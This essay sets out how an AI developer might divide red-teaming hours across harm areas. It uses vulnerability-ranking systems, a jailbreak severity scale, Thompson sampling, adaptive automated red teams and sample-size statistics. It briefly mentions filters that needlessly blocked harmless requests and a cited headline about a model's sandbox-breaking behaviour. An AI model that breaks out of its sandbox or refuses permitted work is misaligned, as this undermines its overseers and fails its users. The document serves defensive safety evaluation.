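Openness can deter attackers. In Brown and Cox's example with two possible attacks, A and B, an attacker who can investigate only B always carries out one of them. If he can investigate both, there is a 28 per cent chance that he finds neither will work and gives up. Convincing evidence that safeguards hold in every language could have a similar effect.

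The Los Angeles police let newspapers and television stations report on their airport program. Taylor and colleagues explain that this doesn't weaken it, since the schedule is designed for attackers who have watched the patrols. The police only need to hide where the checkpoints will be on a given day. A developer gains much less from hiding a random choice of languages to test, because someone using a chatbot can try ten languages in an afternoon and lose at most an account, whereas someone who guesses wrong at the airport may be arrested.

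The developer in the example could safely publish its even split of the cyberattack hours, because the split gives attackers no reason to prefer either language. It should not disclose failures it hasn't yet repaired or languages it hasn't tested.

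## What has software security learned about fixing only some flaws?

Software companies have had backlogs of unfixed flaws for decades because they find flaws faster than they can fix them. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites data from hundreds of companies. The median company fixed 15.5 per cent of its open flaws each month, and a quarter fixed less than 6.6 per cent. Even if no new flaws appeared, the median company would take about four months to clear half its backlog, and the slowest quarter would take at least ten. Security teams have therefore developed several ways to decide what to fix first.

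### Four ways to rank a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10. Its basic score combines how easy an attack is (for example, whether the attacker needs an account or has to get a user to click on something) with how much the attack would harm the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. Many organisations fix everything rated 7 or higher. But CVSS doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and the basic score stays the same when someone publishes working attack code.

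The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It is trained on data from sensors that record attempted attacks around the world, and it updates its scores daily. The third version used 1,477 variables, including the flaw's age, the software's maker and any published attack code. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not account for how much damage an attack would do or what defences an organisation has. *FORGE* (2026) criticises EPSS for treating published attack code as a warning sign without checking that the code works.

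The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it comes too late for the first victims, and an unlisted flaw isn't necessarily safe. When Jacobs and colleagues collected their data, the catalogue had 866 entries, while the sensors behind EPSS had recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws. Some of those attempts will have failed, so the catalogue is missing fewer exploited flaws than this comparison suggests.

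Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it as an alternative to CVSS, and CISA has its own version. Someone answers a few questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how it would affect the organisation's work and the public's well-being. The answers lead to a recommendation, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it at once. SSVC is the only one of the four that includes a direct question about harm to people, but its recommendations depend on good answers. *FORGE* cites a study in which language models consistently erred on the high side and agreed poorly with experts. A developer that uses an AI judge to sort its red-team findings should check for the same bias.

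Ranking by severity alone or by probability alone can put the wrong flaw first, as three invented flaws show.

| Flaw | Chance of exploitation in 30 days | Harm if exploited | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2% | 1,000 units | 20 units |
| Y | 60% | 10 units | 6 units |
| Z | 0.01% | 5,000 units | 0.5 units |

Fixing X prevents the most harm, but a team that ranked by severity would start with Z, and one that ranked by probability would start with Y. Multiplying EPSS by CVSS wouldn't reliably give the right order either, because a flaw rated 9.8 doesn't necessarily do 1.4 times as much damage as one rated 7.

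### Coverage and efficiency

Security researchers compare these strategies with two measures:

coverage = exploited flaws that the strategy selects / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that the strategy selects / all flaws that the strategy selects

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) examines a sample of 6,550 flaws, of which attackers exploited 276. A team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more would fix 813, including 69 of the exploited ones. Its coverage would be 69/276, or 25 per cent, and its efficiency 69/813, or 8.5 per cent.

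A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that the strategy selects. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives 2025 figures for about 239,000 flaws, with the EPSS threshold set so that its coverage matches that of a common CVSS rule.

| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix everything with CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Fix everything above an EPSS v4 threshold | 6% | About the same | 47% |

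The CVSS rule requires about 121,000 repairs, compared with 14,000 for EPSS. Jacobs and colleagues had earlier compared CVSS with the third version of EPSS at roughly equal effort. Fixing flaws with a CVSS rating of 9.1 or higher covered 33.5 per cent of the exploited ones, while using EPSS covered 90.4 per cent. The fifth version of EPSS, released in June 2026, ranks flaws better still. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633, up from 0.514 for the fourth version. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1.

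Empirical Security builds EPSS and sells support for it, so outside tests are valuable. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared CVSS with the fourth version of EPSS on the same budget, 5 per cent of new flaws. They reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after its publication, then counted how many of the selected flaws entered CISA's catalogue in the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Selected by each strategy | Later entered the catalogue | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS | Caught by neither |
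| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Choosing at random would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in 2025, so EPSS did eight times as well as chance. It still missed 60 per cent of them, a much worse result than its developers report, but the tasks differ. The developers count all attacks in the next month, including those on old flaws that attackers have used for years, while Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded any flaw already in the catalogue. Predicting a first listing is probably harder than predicting that a popular attack will continue. The early 2026 figures are too small to show which system is better.

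The CVSS results also depended on how ties were broken. So many flaws scored 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule, earliest publication first, decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places in 2025. In early 2026, CVSS could have made anywhere from one to five catches, depending on which of the tied flaws were chosen. A developer that labels hundreds of red-team findings "critical" will have the same problem, and whoever works from the list will have to choose among them without a ranking.

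Scores also change quickly. One flaw, published in December 2025, had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5 per cent after a week, and both strategies selected it. By day 30, its EPSS probability had risen to 64 per cent, but it had dropped off the CVSS list because a different assessor's CVSS score of 8.8 had taken precedence. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue in March.

### When finding outruns fixing

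AI has greatly increased the number of flaws waiting for repair. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model. Clubic reported in November that the year's total for all flaws had passed 100,000 by the middle of that month, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent. That share amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share applied in 2025, so the extra discoveries are not all harmless.

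Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI had 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have made repairs that the list doesn't show. But even if they had fixed five times as many flaws as listed, nearly four in five would still be open.

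A simple example shows why finding failures faster helps so little. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours, and each failure takes 2 hours to find and 8 to repair and check. The team can repair the most failures, 100, by spending 200 hours on finding and 800 on repairs. If a new tool made finding ten times as fast and the team kept the same split, the team would find 1,000 failures but still repair only 100. Moving most of the finding hours into repairs would raise that to only 122. Halving the repair time instead, without the new tool, would let the team find and repair 167.

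The other 900 findings have some value, because they let the team choose what to repair. If 50 of the 1,000 failures would hurt someone, repairing 100 at random would fix about 5 of them, while repairing the top 100 from a ranking with 30 per cent efficiency would fix 30. But once the team has plenty to choose from, money spent on finding more is mostly wasted, and each unrepaired failure could leak to attackers.

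Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* warns that people tend to prioritise the threats that come to mind first, stop searching when the "fix budget" seems full, and never return to what they ignored. The post recommends asking what can go wrong separately from asking what to do about it. A developer could apply this by briefly searching every test area before starting repairs, then searching further only where its engineers can keep up with the repairs.

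Until now, each hour in the invented example has included the repairs that go with the testing. Suppose instead that the engineers who repair cyber safeguards (area D) can keep up with only 200 hours of testing. If the developer still spends 380 hours there, as the rule of minimising expected harm recommended, the last 180 achieve nothing and the total harm left is 317 units instead of 230. If it stops at 200 and divides the rest again by the same rule, health questions get 451 hours, teenagers in crisis 313 and the small language 36, and the total falls to 273. The small language gets hours here without any special priority, simply because the developer can't use them on cyberattacks. (These figures leave out attackers who switch languages.)

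### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

When the US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a step that CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls unprecedented, it had no agreed way to grade how serious the jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, partly to give developers and governments common terms. It grades each jailbreak on four axes:

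- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that speeds up expert hackers scores higher for capability gain than one that helps only novices. A high rate of false leads lowers the score, because the attacker then needs hacking expertise to tell which leads are real. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work can get zero.

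The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4 (informational, low, medium, high or critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Addition suits such a scale because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. If each point stood for a tripling, one extra point on each of two axes would make a jailbreak nine times as serious. The scale is therefore closer to the formula for expected harm than a sum of scores suggests, although it has no term for the number of victims.

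A jailbreak with zero capability gain is automatically level 0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, because no repair is likely soon, or because it becomes worse when combined with other unrepaired jailbreaks.

The one-way rule makes sense when a company grades failures in its own product, since it has a commercial reason to grade them low. But the rule also prevents reviewers from lowering scores that are too high. If the calculation is one level too high as often as it is one level too low, too many jailbreaks will end up near the top. Ties will be common even without this problem, because the scale has five levels while CVSS has up to 101 possible scores.

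Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the same jailbreak led a model to the same flaw today, both the gain and the level would be zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw and attackers no longer need the model's output.

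A developer that uses the scale therefore has to regrade its backlog as public tools improve. Comparing with available tools can also make every developer's grades too low. If five companies' models all give the same dangerous help, each company could grade its own jailbreak at zero because the other four models already give that help.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, followed Anthropic's draft with another proposal in November 2026. Its CVSS-style system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

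### What carries over to AI testing

Coverage and efficiency would be useful measures for a red team. Security teams spent years fixing flaws by CVSS score before data on attacks showed how much of that work went to flaws nobody exploited. AI developers could start collecting such data now. They could record how they ranked each finding and whether they repaired it, and when a failure later hurts someone, check whether their testers had found it and where they had ranked it. Both measures count every flaw equally, so a developer should also calculate the share of total harm that its repairs prevented.

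The comparison with software is weaker in what counts as a flaw. A software flaw is usually in identifiable lines of code, and a team can check whether a patch has removed it. A model's failure is a tendency to give certain answers, and it may return when someone rewords the request, so a developer can make it less frequent but can't mark it as fixed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* therefore reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 49 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Gemini.

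Such failures are also hard to count. Two testers who get the same dangerous answer with different prompts may have found one weakness or two, so a team that counts prompts can make its backlog look longer or shorter without changing the risk.

Repairs to a model can have wide side effects. Software patches sometimes break other features too, but retraining a model or tightening a filter can change its answers to requests unrelated to the original failure. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5's filters had blocked harmless requests, and that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong. If the safeguards are equally strong, many of the earlier blocks protected nobody, and a developer should consider such needless blocks when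 it decides what to fix first.

An AI developer can update a model that runs on its own servers for everyone at once, whereas a software maker often has to wait for each customer to install a patch. It can't do this for models whose weights people have already downloaded.

The most serious limit concerns harm without an attacker. EPSS and CISA's catalogue cover only attacks, and Anthropic's scale measures only what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. A dangerous answer to a teenager in crisis helps no attacker, so it would get the lowest rating on all three. The reasoning behind the Log4Shell case also fails here, because a chatbot that offers a self-harm method to a teenager who wasn't looking for it does harm even though the method may be easy to find online.

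If the invented developer followed attack data alone, it would give all 1,000 hours to cyberattacks. On the generous assumption that attackers don't switch languages, that would nearly eliminate the harm in area D but leave about 653 units of harm in total, more than twice as much as an equal split. SSVC's question about public well-being is a better model for the other three areas, because a tester can ask who would be hurt, and how badly, whether or not anyone is attacking.

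## How should the split change as test results come in?

Every split so far sets the hours for each area before testing starts, using estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer could instead use the results of early tests to decide which area to test next. The difficulty is choosing between areas where the team has already found failures and areas it knows little about. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing what each pays out.

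### Thompson sampling, step by step

A widely used method for bandit problems comes from a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The developer keeps a belief about the failure rate in each test area, in the form of a probability for every possible rate. Before any tests, it can treat all rates from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After f failures and s passes, the belief takes a shape called a beta distribution, whose average is

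(f + 1) / (f + s + 2)

and which narrows as results accumulate. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one failure rate at random from the belief about each area, so that likelier rates come up more often.
2. Multiply each draw by the area's impact, meaning people × exposure × severity.
3. Run one test in the area with the highest product.
4. Update the belief about that area.

In the invented example, yearly harm starts at 400, 200, 50 and 400 units in areas A to D. If the model fails equally often in all four, the areas' impacts are in the ratio 8:4:1:8. Two rounds of testing might go like this.

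| | A. Health questions | B. Teenagers in crisis | C. Small language | D. Cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Round 1: rate drawn | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Round 1: product | 2.4 | **2.8** | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Round 2: rate drawn | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Round 2: product | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | **4.8** |

The first test goes to area B, teenagers in crisis, and the model answers safely. The average of the belief about B falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so B will tend to get lower draws. In the second round, area D has the highest product. The model helps the attacker there, and the average for D rises to 2/3. Area B can still have the highest product in a later round, because after one pass the belief is still wide enough to sometimes produce a high draw. After hundreds of tests, the draws stay close to the observed failure rate, and the method mostly returns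 to the areas where failures do the most harm.

Treating all failure rates as equally likely is a poor starting point for estimating rare failures. After 100 tests with no failures, the estimated rate is still about 1 per cent, which is ten times too high if the model fails once in a thousand conversations. A developer can start from the results for its previous model instead, but any mistakes in those results will carry over to the new estimate.

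### Two trials of adaptive testing

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested the method on 824 recorded trials of a customer-service agent for an airline. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both the agent and the customers. The trials covered 70 scenarios, such as cancelling a booking, with impact scores from 1 (looking up information) to 5 (an irreversible action). Each time a method chose a scenario, it received the result of one of that scenario's recorded trials. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of what an ideal method that knew every result in advance would have found.

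| Impact-weighted failures found | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform testing | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The version in the last row also estimates the failure rates of untried scenarios from features such as whether they involve a payment. With 50 trials, it used less than 3 per cent on the 24 scenarios that never failed, compared with about a third for uniform testing. The lead shrinks as the budget grows and is necessarily zero at 824 trials, when every method has covered everything. At the smallest budget, most of the gain doesn't depend on Thompson sampling. A simpler rule, which multiplied impact by the observed failure rate and picked at random one time in ten, did about as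 well as the plain version.

A red team should expect a smaller gain than this. The score counts every repeat failure of a scenario as a new find, although a team learns much less from demonstrating the same weakness again. The airline agent also failed in roughly four trials out of ten, so even 50 trials produced many failures to guide the method. If failures happened once in a thousand trials, 50 trials would produce none about 95 per cent of the time, and the method would have to rely almost entirely on the impact scores. The test was also limited to a replay of one old model in one domain.

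*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red team built by Microsoft researchers, in which one model writes the tests and another judges the target's answers. The program runs at least one test in each of 12 risk categories before it pursues any weakness, then mostly chooses categories by Thompson sampling, without impact scores. It also has to vary the persona, language or format of its tests, because it might otherwise keep sending small variations on one successful prompt.

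In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 tried each category once and found nothing, so a team that stopped there would have reported no weaknesses. The 13th test found one, and 58 of the last 87 tests went to the two weakest categories.

The program found more failures than a fixed set of prompts for every model with a comparison available. Zhang and colleagues warn that the share of its tests that fail is not a failure rate in real use, and one of their experiments shows how much the two could differ. They tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with 49 pairings of test-writer and judge. Between 8 and 77 per cent of the tests failed, depending on the pairing, while the fixed prompts produced failures at most 5.5 per cent of the time. Longer runs didn't remove this variation. With one test-writer, the share of failures had nearly levelled off after 285 cases, but at 28 per cent with one judge and 77 per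 cent with another.

### Finding failures and measuring rates

An adaptive search deliberately concentrates tests where the model fails, so its failure rate is higher than the rate users encounter. Suppose the model fails half the time on a subject that makes up 1 per cent of real conversations, and 1 per cent of the time on everything else. Users will encounter a failure in about 1.5 per cent of conversations, but a tester who spends 90 of 100 tests on the weak subject will see about 45 failures. This helps someone looking for faults to repair, but using that 45 per cent rate to estimate harm to users would overstate it thirtyfold.

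Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show the same difference in actual tests. They gave 5,694 risky prompts to a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and collected five answers to each, then repeated the test with 150 answers to each. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 per cent, so five answers per prompt were enough to measure the overall rate. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554, so the five-answer test had missed about half of the prompts that could fail.

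They mainly wanted to know which of the prompts that had not yet failed deserve more testing. They trained a program to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, using only the first five answers. Among the 4,923 prompts that had passed all five times, the 10 per cent that the program ranked riskiest contained 25 per cent of those that later failed. For a second model, Gemma 3n, the figure was 19 per cent. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well, and a red team could do that without training anything. Most of the later failures were outside the top 10 per cent, so a low ranking does not show that a prompt is safe.

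Some of the hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes, since its verdicts matched a human's on only 80 per cent of a sample of answers. With 150 answers per prompt, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand would make 14 per cent of prompts with only safe answers look faulty. Only 3.8 per cent of Gemma's clean-looking prompts later failed, which suggests false alarms were rarer than one in a thousand.

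Adaptive testing can also reduce the number of runs needed for measurement if it targets uncertainty instead of failures. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how many tasks a model completes reliably by sending each new run to the task whose result would reduce their uncertainty most. On two sets of tasks for AI agents, this took about 43 per cent fewer runs than testing every task equally. It saved almost no runs on a set of harmful requests that the model nearly always refused, at least with the strict definition of reliability they used there.

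Whether a developer can change its plan midway depends on the statistics it uses. The estimates of Kher and colleagues remain valid when the tester uses earlier results to choose what to test next. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for predicting how many answers a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one. Its guarantee fails if the tester adjusts the number of attempts after seeing the answers. A developer without a statistician can avoid the problem by running two separate sets of tests. One is adaptive and looks for failures, while the other measures how often they happen, using a fixed number of tests drawn at random from realistic conversations.

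### How many tests does a rate take?

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Doctors use the same "rule of three" for complications that have not yet happened. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact numbers of clean trials needed for 95 per cent confidence: 29 for a bound of one in ten, 299 for one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand. The approximation is slightly too cautious for small samples. After 20 clean trials it gives 15 per cent, while the exact figure in *Physical AI* (2026) is 13.9.

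The formula doesn't include population size, so it takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure to show that the model fails less than once in a thousand, whether the population is 100 million adults or the 100,000 speakers of a small language. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, each area takes 250 hours. The invented developer could use its entire budget showing this in all four areas and have no time left to fix anything.

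Even a model that meets the requirement might not get through testing without a failure. If it fails on average once in 10,000 conversations, a tenth of the allowed rate, it still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000. Showing that a repair has worked also takes a lot of testing. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of a model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

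When failures are common, the margin of error gives a rough idea of how much testing a developer did. For a measured share p, the 95 per cent margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Anthropic's figure for long conversations about suicide and self-harm is 60 per cent, ±14 points. If that margin is a 95 per cent interval, the sample was about 47 independent conversations (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.14²). If it is one standard error, the sample was only about 12. Cutting a 95 per cent margin to 5 points would take about 370 conversations.

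All of these counts assume independent trials, and red-teaming prompts often aren't independent. A team may write one scenario and reword it 25 times. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are worth about 294 and a developer that wanted 3,000 independent trials would need 10,200 prompts. Asking the same question repeatedly causes similar trouble. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, acknowledges that if the answers are correlated, the margin of error will look too small. A developer that reports a failure rate of 0 per cent should therefore also report how many trials it ran and what it counted as one.

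The correction is much larger for skilled attackers. An expert who sends a hundred requests, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. The 6,500 requests that Trajectory Labs sent to Fable 5.1 may therefore amount to far fewer independent trials.

One such trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a team's attack campaigns succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, all without a failure, to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from half that rate with equal confidence. But if the campaigns also succeed against 85 per cent of safe models, one failed campaign lowers the odds by only a third. A developer can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by having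 its testers attack a model with known faults.

### Dividing a measuring budget

For measurement, there is an exact answer to how a fixed number of tests should be divided. Jerzy Neyman published it in 1934 for surveys. The most precise estimate of an average across several groups comes from making each group's sample proportional to

N × S

where N is the size of the group and S the standard deviation of results within it. For a test that the model either passes or fails, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when it fails half the time. A group in which every result is the same needs hardly any tests. If tests cost more in one group, the developer also divides by the square root of the cost, so a language whose conversations cost four times as much to review gets about half the sample it otherwise would.

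The table applies this to 3,000 conversations in areas A, B and C, assuming the same failure rate in each. It leaves out area D because attackers aren't a random sample of users. To measure total harm instead of the average failure rate, the developer replaces the number of people with the impact.

| What the developer wants to measure | A | B | C | Highest plausible rate in C if all its tests pass |
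| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average failure rate across users | 2,967 | 30 | 3 | 63% |
| Total harm | 1,846 | 923 | 231 | 1.3% |
| The rate in each area, equally well | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The design in the first row is the best possible for its purpose, but it gives the developer almost no information about the small language. A single average over all users is therefore the wrong target for anyone who cares about particular populations. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) mentions this risk in its own method and recommends minimum quotas for each group.

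A further problem is that S depends on the failure rate, which the developer is trying to measure. For AI tests, *Position* (2025) proposes running a small sample everywhere, estimating S from the results and using the formula to divide the remaining tests. But if the model fails 2 per cent of the time in some group, there is an 82 per cent chance that ten trial conversations will all pass. The estimate of S is then zero, and the group gets no more tests.

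Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with error rates from 2 to 35 per cent. Depending on the budget, this two-step procedure had a squared error 4 to 38 times that of the ideal split, while giving every group the same number of tests had a squared error about 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal. Their own method draws a value for the unknown S at random from a probability distribution over its possible values, as Thompson sampling does with failure rates, and its squared error was at most 14 per cent above the ideal. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a cruder fix, which is to set a minimum sample for every group and keep the estimate of S at or above a small positive number.

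### When the method stops looking

A search for failures can abandon a population in the same way. If one in ten tests would fail for speakers of the small language, the first five will still all pass 59 per cent of the time. A rule that always tests the area with the highest observed failure rate would then estimate this area's rate at zero and never return to it while failures keep turning up elsewhere. Thompson sampling can return to it, because it accounts for how uncertain an estimate from five tests is. But it can also neglect a small population from the start. With the impacts used earlier, area C has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the first test, because its draw has to beat numbers up to eight times as large.

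More testing won't correct the mistake if the testers can't read the language. They may send machine translations that no native speaker would write, or rely on a judge that misses most harmful answers. Suppose the model fails 20 per cent of the tests in the small language and 10 per cent in English, but the judge detects only a quarter of the failures in the small language. The observed rates will be 5 per cent in the small language and 10 per cent in English. An adaptive method will then move tests towards English, even though the model fails more often in the small language, and further results will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

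Sometimes there are no results to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues sorted their tests by the ability each one exercised, one set of fixed prompts had supplied no data on how six of the seven models behaved across languages. Using their adaptive program, they then found that this was Gemini's weakest area, although they don't report how many tests produced the score. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn more generally against treating a scenario with few trials as safe, because it is unexamined.

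The usual protection is an exploration reserve, a part of the budget spread across every area regardless of the results so far. It can be a random share, like the one choice in ten in the simple airline rule, or a fixed number of tests. One test per category, as in Microsoft's program, is a very small reserve, because a model that fails 10 per cent of the time will pass a single test nine times out of ten.

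In the example, 25 hours at five minutes a conversation would allow 300 conversations in the small language. Suppose the developer uses those hours only for measuring and divides the other 975 to minimise expected harm. If its estimate of 50 units for area C is right, the check raises the total harm left from 230 units to 238. If the true figure is 500, the check will usually reveal it, and the developer can redivide its hours and leave about 421 units instead of 680. The check is worth doing if the developer thinks there is more than about a 3 per cent chance that its estimate is wrong by this much. It would be hard to argue that the chance is lower for a language it has never tested.

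This argument rests on what the developer doesn't know, so it weakens as the developer learns more, unlike the fairness argument for guaranteeing every population some hours. The reserve for an area can shrink once 300 conversations have confirmed a low rate there. It should grow again when the developer retrains the model or changes its filters, because the earlier results describe a system that people no longer use.

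The reserve also has to pay for people who know the language. Before trusting a clean result, they can write some harmful answers, mix them into the conversations, and see how many the judge catches. If it catches half, 300 clean conversations put the failure rate below about 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

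## How can the rules be combined, and how should the split be justified?

The rules discussed so far divide the invented developer's thousand hours very differently. The table compares them with a compromise that guarantees speakers of the small language (area C) at least 100 hours and divides the other 900 to minimise expected harm. All the figures assume that attackers keep using the common language whatever the developer does.

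| Split | A. Health questions | B. Teenagers in crisis | C. Small language | D. Cyberattacks | Total harm left per year | Greatest personal risk per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal hours | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 301 | 143 |
| Expected harm | 380 | 241 | 0 | 380 | 230 | 500 |
| Severity weight of 1.7 on B and C | 336 | 303 | 26 | 336 | 237 | 440 |
| Floor of 100 hours for C, the rest by expected harm | 346 | 208 | 100 | 346 | 243 | 303 |
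| Maximin | 0 | 408 | 592 | 0 | 829 | 26 |

### What fairness costs

Compared with minimising expected harm, the floor lowers the greatest personal risk by 197 per million and adds 13 units of total harm. Harm to speakers of the small language falls by about 20 units, while harm in each of the other three areas rises by about 11. One of those areas is teenagers in crisis, the second-worst-off group, whose risk rises from 60 to 71 per million. If the developer takes the 100 hours only from health questions and cyberattacks, the teenagers' risk stays at 60 and total harm is 244 units, about one more than when all three areas lose hours.

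The severity weight costs about half as much as the floor, but it mainly helps the teenagers. The equal split adds 71 units and is a poor way to protect the worst-off. The developer could give area C the same 250 hours, divide the rest by expected harm and leave 287 units instead of 301, with the greatest risk still at 143. (The teenagers would do worse, at 91 per million instead of 57.)

Each increase in the floor adds more total harm than the one before and lowers the greatest risk by less. The first 50 hours of a floor for area C add about 5 units of total harm and lower the greatest risk by 111 per million. Raising the floor from 200 hours to 250 adds 18 units and lowers the risk by 41 per million.

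These comparisons change if attackers switch languages. If all the cyber hours go to the common language, the 400 units in area D remain under every split, and the totals for the first four rows are all between 563 and 586. The choice between those rules matters much less than whether the developer also tests for cyberattacks in the small language. Dividing each row's cyber hours evenly between the two languages lowers the totals to 400 for the equal split, 325 for expected harm, 335 for the severity weight and 340 for the floor. The maximin total is still 829, because maximin assigns no hours to cyberattacks in either language.

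### A procedure in four layers

A developer can combine the rules by first setting floors, then working out the cyber hours from the routes open to attackers, then dividing the remaining hours according to severity-weighted expected harm, while keeping a reserve for exploration. The next table adds these steps one at a time, on the assumptions that attackers switch to whichever language is weaker and that the reserve prevents no harm.

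| Layer added | A | B | C | D | Reserve | Total harm left | Greatest personal risk per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor of 100 hours for C | 346 | 208 | 100 | 346, all in the common language | 0 | 572 | 303 |
| Cyber hours set by attackers' options | 329 | 190 | 100 | 381, half in each language | 0 | 339 | 303 |
| Severity weight of 1.7 on B and C | 302 | 270 | 100 | 328, half in each language | 0 | 347 | 303 |
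| Reserve of 50 hours | 290 | 257 | 100 | 303, half in each language | 50 | 367 | 303 |

A floor is justified because speakers of the small language can fairly object to a very high risk when lowering it would leave everyone else only slightly worse off. It also has a practical use, since a developer that spends no hours on a language learns nothing about it. The figure of 100 hours is arbitrary, and so is the decision about who qualifies. Applying this floor to ten languages like the one in area C would use up the whole budget. To see how much the figure matters, the developer can try floors of 50 and 150 hours. With attackers who stay put, a 50-hour floor leaves 235 units and a greatest risk of 389 per million, while a 150-hour floor leaves 255 units and a greatest risk of 236 per million.

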